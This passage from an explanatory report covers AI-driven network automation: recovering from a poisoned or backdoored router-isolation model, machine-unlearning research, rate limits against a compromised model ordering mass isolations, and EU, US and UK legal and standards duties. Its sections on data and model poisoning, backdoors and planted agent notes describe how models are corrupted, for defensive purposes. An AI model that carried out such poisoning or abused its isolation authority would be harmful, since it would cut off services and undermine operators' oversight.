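CyberScoop quotes Viasat's statement that the modems, unlike the American routers, were "not permanently unusable". Viasat needed up to 36 hours to establish what had happened to the modems' memory, and further attacks on the network continued for weeks. An operator in this position has to clean the management network before restoring the devices, or the attacker can send the same commands again.

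In August 2025, security agencies from the United States and 12 other countries issued a joint advisory on Chinese state-sponsored intruders who spy on telecom and other networks. It describes how they altered routers' access lists to let themselves back in. The agencies warn that a partial response may alert the intruders, and that removing them completely may require finding all their access before closing it everywhere at once.

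This advice conflicts with automatic isolation. Disconnecting the branch router at 02:14 could warn a spy who also controls 20 other routers, but waiting could give a destructive attacker time to erase them. A classifier's score doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of intruder. If the evidence points to long-term spying, an engineer may reasonably keep the router connected and monitor it closely, but software should not make that choice alone.

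### Withdrawing a suspect model

An attacker can compromise a model by changing its file, poisoning its training data, or planting text in an agent's stored notes. ETSI's security specification requires a self-managing network to be able to "recommend or trigger" measures against risks to a deployed model, which leaves open whether a person or software decides. Stopping the model from changing the network is easy to reverse, so the engineer on call should be able to do it without waiting for proof of a compromise.

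The operator should save the model file, its settings and its recent inputs before replacing anything. The model can keep running on a copy of the telemetry, with no access to devices, so that investigators can study its behaviour. Meanwhile, people and fixed rules make its decisions. Fixed rules will probably protect the network less well than the model, as in Ghanem's factory simulation, so the operator may need extra staff until the model is restored.

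Finding the last clean version of the model requires a record of which data went into each version. Suppose the supplier retrains the classifier every Sunday, and traffic from the compromised router first entered the training data on Tuesday 3 March. The latest candidate is the version from Sunday 1 March. A matching hash shows that this file hasn't changed since the supplier stored it, but it doesn't show that the training data was clean, and good accuracy doesn't rule out a backdoor.

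The investigation also has to cover anything passed from one version to the next. If each version starts from the previous one's settings, deleting the bad records from this week's data leaves their earlier influence in place. A threshold that engineers adjusted to suit a poisoned model may be wrong for a clean one. For a language-model agent, the operator should also check its instructions, saved notes and tool permissions, because replacing the model would not help if the new one read the same planted note.

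### Does removing the poisoned data repair the model?

The most reliable way to repair a poisoned model is to retrain it from a clean starting point without the poisoned data. This can be slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove the influence of particular examples from a trained model, an approach called machine unlearning.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) describes a training method that makes examples easier to remove later. It divides the data into separate parts and trains a model on each, as in the voting defence against poisoning. To remove an example, the operator retrains only the model that used it. On two standard datasets, this was 2.45 and 4.63 times as fast as retraining everything.

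The saving shrinks quickly if the poisoned examples are spread across the parts. With 15 parts and k poisoned examples placed at random, the expected share of models to retrain is 1 − (14/15)ᵏ. That is about 7% for one example, 50% for 10 and 97% for 50. An operator could instead keep all of a branch's data in the same part, so that one compromised router would affect only one model. But each model would then be trained on fewer kinds of branch, which could make it less accurate.

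Other methods, which adjust the finished model without fully retraining any part of it, have a poor record against poisoning. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several of them on image classifiers and language models, and found that they failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning, even with a fairly large computing budget. Some of these methods had done well on privacy tests, which check whether a model still reveals that it was trained on a deleted example. An operator therefore shouldn't accept a supplier's privacy test as evidence that a poisoned model is safe.

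Even full retraining works only if the operator finds enough of the bad data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel et al., 2024) found that most methods, including retraining without the known bad examples, required identifying most of the manipulated data. One method had limited success when only a small portion was identified. These experiments did not use network traffic, but they suggest that excluding all data from the affected router and period is safer than deleting only the records that look suspicious.

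The operator should then test the new model on the traffic from the incident, on variations of it and on data from branches that the model has not seen. Even if the model catches all 300 test attacks, it could still miss up to about 1% of similar attacks. The tests may also omit the pattern that activates a backdoor. The model should therefore only give advice at first, and somebody outside the training team should decide when it may act again.

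### Reviewing earlier decisions

Repairing the model doesn't correct the decisions it has already made. A wrongly isolated branch may still be offline, and a compromised router that the model classified as healthy may still be connected. A review of those decisions should begin at the earliest plausible date of the compromise rather than the date somebody noticed it.

Scoring 5,000 routers every hour produces 1.08 million scores in nine days. Nobody can review them all by hand, but the operator can run a clean model on the stored inputs and compare its scores with the original ones. If the two models disagreed in 0.1% of cases, people would have 1,080 to examine, which would take 90 hours at five minutes each.

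Reviewers should first check changes that still affect the network, including isolations, filter rules and exceptions that let traffic through. They should then check the "healthy" verdicts on routers that exchanged traffic with the compromised branch. They also need to check alerts that people closed on the model's advice.

A clean model will repeat the old mistake if it receives the same false telemetry. If an intruder may have controlled a router, reviewers should use records from head office or neighbouring equipment instead of the router's own. They should also correct any training labels that came from the suspect decisions and recalculate the model's success rate. Otherwise the operator could give the model more authority because of successes that never happened.

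### Preventing mass isolation

An attacker who compromised a model with permission to isolate routers could use it to order the operator to disconnect every branch. Like the commands sent to Viasat's modems, each command would be valid and come from a trusted system. Checking commands one at a time might not reveal the attack, because isolating any single branch could be reasonable.

The network-wide limit of three isolations an hour, each expiring after 60 minutes, would reduce the damage, because no more than three branches could be offline at once without a person's approval. The attacker could still disconnect 24 different branches over an eight-hour night, so the software should also alert an engineer and pause further isolations if it keeps reaching the limit. The limit has to be in the separate program that sends the commands, where the model can't change it.

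Independent confirmation matters even more when the model is suspect. If an attacker can make it flag any router, the flag provides no evidence about which ones are compromised. Suppose that one router in 5,000 is compromised, and that a separate test detects it 99% of the time but wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy routers. The chance that a router failing this test is compromised is

0.99 / (0.99 + 4,999 × 0.001) ≈ 17%.

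Isolation would then be worthwhile only if an intruder would do about six times as much damage as the loss of service. Another model trained on the same poisoned data would be little help, because it could make the same mistakes. Login records from a server that neither the router nor the model can alter would be more useful.

The limit is a disadvantage when an attack spreads quickly. If an intruder moved from one branch to 16 in four hours, software could isolate at most 12 of them in that time. The operator could let two engineers jointly raise the limit after checking evidence that doesn't come from the model. The operator could also prepare a milder measure for the whole network, such as blocking traffic between branches while leaving telephones and card payments working.

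## What do laws and standards require?

The records, overrides and recovery steps described so far are mostly good engineering practice. Whether the law requires any of them depends on who runs the network, which country it is in, and what the software is for.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 sets the most detailed duties. It sorts AI systems by risk and applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" ones. Under the Act, the *provider* develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer* uses it. For the branch router, the model supplier would normally be the provider and the operator would be the deployer, although an operator that trains its own classifier could be both.

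### Does the AI Act cover these systems?

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act (SpringLex, 2024) lists the high-risk uses, which include AI systems intended as "safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure". Such infrastructure includes public telecom networks, cloud services and data centres.

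*Recital 55* of the Act describes a safety component as a system that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or the health and safety of people and property. The recital excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but is not a rule, and Annex III does not repeat the exclusion.

In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on how to apply these provisions. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, a system is high-risk under this entry only if it meets three conditions:

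1. Its intended use is as a safety component.
2. That use concerns the management and operation of the listed infrastructure.
3. The organisation using it is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

A retailer that runs its own branch network would probably fail the third condition, whatever its software does. A telecom company that runs the network for the retailer might meet it, in which case the answer would depend on each system's purpose.

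The isolation model exists only to contain intruders, so the cybersecurity exclusion should apply. *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples from the European Commission, treats a similar system, which monitors an electricity network's traffic for intrusions, as not high-risk. That system only alerts staff and runs separately from the equipment that controls the grid, whereas the isolation model disconnects routers. This difference probably does not matter, because the recital refers to a component's purpose and not its authority, but none of the examples is a security system that acts on its own.

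A configuration agent that also repairs faults and moves traffic can't rely on the cybersecurity exclusion, but it may be exempt for another reason. The Commission's examples also exclude systems that manage trouble tickets, optimise a network or predict its load. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, adds a similar exemption to the Act itself, under which AI used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency or automation is not a safety component.

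Under the next paragraph of the amendment, a system is not exempt if its failure would endanger health and safety. In the Rogers outage, a configuration change left many people unable to reach the emergency number. A designated telecom operator whose agent can make such changes therefore has reason to treat the agent as possibly high-risk. The same argument could apply to the isolation model if a single wrong decision by the model could cut off emergency calls across a region, since an article of the Act outweighs a recital. However, Annex III covers only systems *intended* as safety components, and the Commission interprets this narrowly.

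The Commission's examples don't settle which systems are high-risk, partly because they are hard to reconcile. For electricity grids, anomaly detection that supports decisions about grid stability or shutdown is high-risk, but anomaly detection whose findings a human operator checks is not. Many real systems would fit both descriptions. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

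### Could the router itself bring the model into scope?

An AI system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. A branch router that has Wi-Fi or a mobile modem is radio equipment, which is one of the regulated categories.

The cybersecurity exclusion does not apply here. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a cybersecurity component of a product can count as a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports that the Commission took a similar view of radio equipment in an earlier document.

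The July amendments narrow this route. A product no longer meets the assessment condition if it needs outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. The draft guidelines also exclude purely financial loss and minor service degradation from "endangerment". An outage that stops a shop from taking card payments for a morning would therefore not count, but one that cuts off a clinic's emergency line might.

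For most operators, then, the classifier that flags the branch router is probably not a high-risk system. A configuration agent in a national telecom network is harder to classify. To be safe, an operator can require high-risk compliance in its contract with the supplier, and McCann FitzGerald note that the operator need not reveal whether it is a designated critical entity.

### Duties for a high-risk system

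Article 12 requires a high-risk system to log events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system. The Act lists specific fields to log only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometrics. The provider of a network agent therefore has considerable freedom to decide whether to log refusals, model versions and full prompts. Article 12 doesn't mention protecting the logs from tampering.

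Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Six months is short for investigating intrusions. If a spy entered the branch router in January and an engineer discovered the intrusion in September, the operator could lawfully have deleted the records of the classifier's first "healthy" verdicts. An operator could argue that the system's purpose requires longer storage, but the Act leaves that judgement to the companies.

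*Oversight.* Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system in a safe state

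Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action, so software that isolates a router and notifies an engineer afterwards could comply. It also sets no minimum for how well people perform. A system whose reviewers approved most dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, could still have every feature on the list. For an agent that has just isolated a branch, a "safe" stop could mean either keeping the isolation or undoing it.

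Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An on-call engineer who needs a manager's permission to reconnect a branch arguably lacks that authority.

*Explanation.* Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output. Article 86 gives people affected by some decisions based on high-risk AI a right to an explanation, but it excludes the systems that Annex III lists under critical infrastructure. The branch manager would therefore have to rely on the contract with the operator to find out why the telephones stopped working.

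*Robustness.* Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must withstand faults, for which the Act suggests backup or fail-safe plans. It must also resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour through methods such as data poisoning, model poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. A recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that attackers may exploit the infrastructure beneath a model. The Act sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate", so it doesn't determine whether a classifier that misses 5% of adapted attacks would pass.

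Official technical standards are supposed to make such duties concrete. A provider that follows a *harmonised standard*, one published in the EU's Official Journal for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk AI, which covers quality management. Standards on logging, oversight and robustness were still in development.

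Under the July amendments, a high-risk system that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets that law's conditions. This avoids duplicate assessments. How much it helps oversight will depend on whether assessors test for attacks on the model as well as for ordinary software flaws.

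### When the duties start

The AI Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, but the July amendments postponed the high-risk duties.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for Annex III uses, including critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | They start for safety components of regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply |

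Other systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model of system, so a supplier that sold its first copy in November 2027 could keep selling the same design to new customers without meeting the new duties.

This rule suits a machine with a fixed design better than a network classifier that the supplier retrains every week. The amendment does not mention retraining. If retraining counts as a significant design change, the exemption would end almost at once. If it doesn't, the model could drift far from the version that qualified for the exemption.

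### NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, will probably matter more to most operators because it applies to organisations regardless of what software they use. It covers public telecom networks and many companies that manage other firms' networks. Member states implement it through national law, so the details vary by country.

Article 21 requires organisations to manage their cybersecurity risks through measures such as incident handling, backups, disaster recovery and access control. It doesn't mention explaining or overriding automated decisions.

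The Commission's Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 sets more specific rules for some digital businesses, including managed service providers. A company hired to run the branch network could be one of these. If so, it must log administrators' activity and changes to critical configurations, as appropriate, and protect the logs from unauthorised changes. It must also document changes to its systems and, depending on the risk, test them beforehand. If an emergency prevents it from following the normal procedure for a change, it must record the result and explain why.

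An automatic isolation could fit that emergency provision. The decision record would then need to include the reason for skipping the normal steps, such as "supporting evidence from head office, no answer from the engineer in five minutes". If a company used the provision every night, it would be hard to justify those changes as emergencies.

The Cyber Resilience Act places duties on manufacturers of routers, network management software and intrusion detection systems, whether or not these products contain AI. Its security requirements include recording relevant internal activity and, with some exceptions, letting users reset a product to its original state. Both would help with recovery, unless an intruder has altered the firmware.

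### United States and United Kingdom

US federal telecom rules concentrate on reporting outages. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has long required providers to report a telephone outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and could affect at least 900,000 user-minutes. If isolation cut off the 41 people at one branch, the outage would take about 15 days to reach that total. If it cut off 5,000 branches of that size, the outage would reach the total in under five minutes, and the operator would have to report it only if it lasted at least 30 minutes. These rules do not cover how a provider approves a change or what its software must log about a decision.

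The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires covered companies to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours, but the duty starts only when an implementing rule takes effect. The US cybersecurity agency CISA proposed that rule in 2024.

US electricity companies face stricter change control. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's mandatory reliability standards require that, for their more important control systems, companies authorise and document changes to the baseline configuration and keep security event logs for 90 days where technically feasible. An agent that configured routers inside such a system would have to follow these rules.

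The United Kingdom's 2022 security regulations for public telecom networks require one authorised person to propose a significant or manual change to a security-critical function and another responsible person to approve it. A function is security-critical if its operation could materially affect all or a material part of the network. A controller that can disconnect thousands of branch routers might meet this definition, though a single branch router is unlikely to.

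On its face, this rule prevents software from both proposing and approving a significant change. An operator could have one engineer propose a containment rule and another approve it in advance, but the regulations leave open whether that is enough. The government's accompanying code of practice also calls for 13 months of logs from equipment that performs security-critical functions, more than twice the AI Act's minimum.

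Reporting deadlines differ so much that a company working in several countries needs to prepare for the shortest.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Covered organisations | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report within a month of the notification |
| AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | Usually 15 days for a serious incident, 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
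| FCC outage rules | Most US telephone providers | First notice in 120 minutes, initial report in 72 hours, final report in 30 days |
| UK telecom rules | Public telecom providers | As soon as reasonably practicable |

A two-hour deadline is short if the people who must report an outage are also trying to end it. In an outage like Rogers's, the first notice would have to describe the effects without explaining the cause, and a good decision record would help explain it later.

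### Technical standards

A technical standard usually binds an operator only if a contract or a law refers to it. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims conformity, and "should" marks a recommendation. ETSI also publishes studies, called group reports, that set no requirements.

ZSM 014, the security specification that ETSI published in March 2024, is the most directly relevant because it covers closed loops. Its requirements include:

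- logs of every registration, login and access request, with the result
- audit reports for a particular service, customer or part of the network
- automatic detection of security incidents in a closed loop, and automatic reactions to them
- detection of forged or deceptive *intents*, the high-level goals that people give the network
- tests of a deployed model's resistance to attack

The required logs would show who opened the management system at 02:14, but not why the classifier scored the router at 0.94. The specification requires only that the architecture "support" each capability, so an operator could buy a conforming system and never run the tests. A conforming product must be able to react to an incident automatically, but the security requirements do not cover explaining a decision or letting a person refuse or reverse one.

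ETSI also considered human oversight in a study, *Zero-touch network and Service Management (ZSM); Closed-Loop Automation; Part 3* (2023), or ZSM 009-3. Its scope includes ways to set and evaluate levels of oversight and autonomy. The study covers possible requirements and recommendations for later standards, so operators can use it as a source of ideas but not as a standard to conform to.

ZSM 017 is also a group report. *Operator-Controlled 6G* (Soldani, 2026) describes it as applying zero-trust principles to closed loops, which means checking each request for access instead of trusting anything already inside the network. This would help against a compromised application, but a program with valid permission could still send a bad command.

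ETSI's baseline for AI security, EN 304 223, applies to AI systems generally. It requires operators to log system and user actions and to plan for recovery from attacks aimed at AI. It also recommends designs that allow human oversight and make outputs easy for people to assess. The baseline developed from a British government code of practice. It does not give the legal presumption that comes with a harmonised standard.

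3GPP's specification TS 28.105 covers the management of machine learning in mobile networks, including how management software trains, tests, deploys and deactivates models. Deactivating a model stops it from making further decisions but doesn't reverse an isolation that has already happened. A related 3GPP study, TR 28.908, considers explainability and robustness.

The O-RAN Alliance, which develops the O-RAN specifications, publishes security requirements on matters such as authentication, signed software and logging. It also publishes technical reports on threats, including those to machine learning. The requirements control which applications may run and what they may access, but they can't guarantee that an authorised xApp makes good decisions.

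NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) comes closest to covering every need. It recommends that organisations document their systems, explain their models, test their security, plan for recovery and assign responsibility for switching off a system that misbehaves. The framework is voluntary and deliberately general, and it does not specify time limits, log fields or error rates. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning provides terms and methods but sets no requirements.

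The table compares the instruments that set duties or recommendations for operators or AI systems. "Required" in an ETSI row applies only to those who claim conformity. "General" means the duty covers security as a whole without mentioning AI models.

| Instrument | Records | Explanation | Override | Recovery | Attack resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems only | Required | Required for the deployer | Required | Required in broad terms | Required |
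| NIS2 and its 2024 implementing regulation | Required for managed service providers, among others | Absent | Absent | Required, general | Required, general |
| FCC outage rules | Absent, apart from outage reports | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| UK telecom security rules | Required | Absent | Required as prior approval of significant changes | Required, general | Required, general |
| ETSI ZSM 014 | Required for access, absent for a model's reasons | Absent | Absent | Required | Required |
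| ETSI EN 304 223 | Required | Recommended | Recommended | Required as a plan | Required |
| NIST AI framework | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
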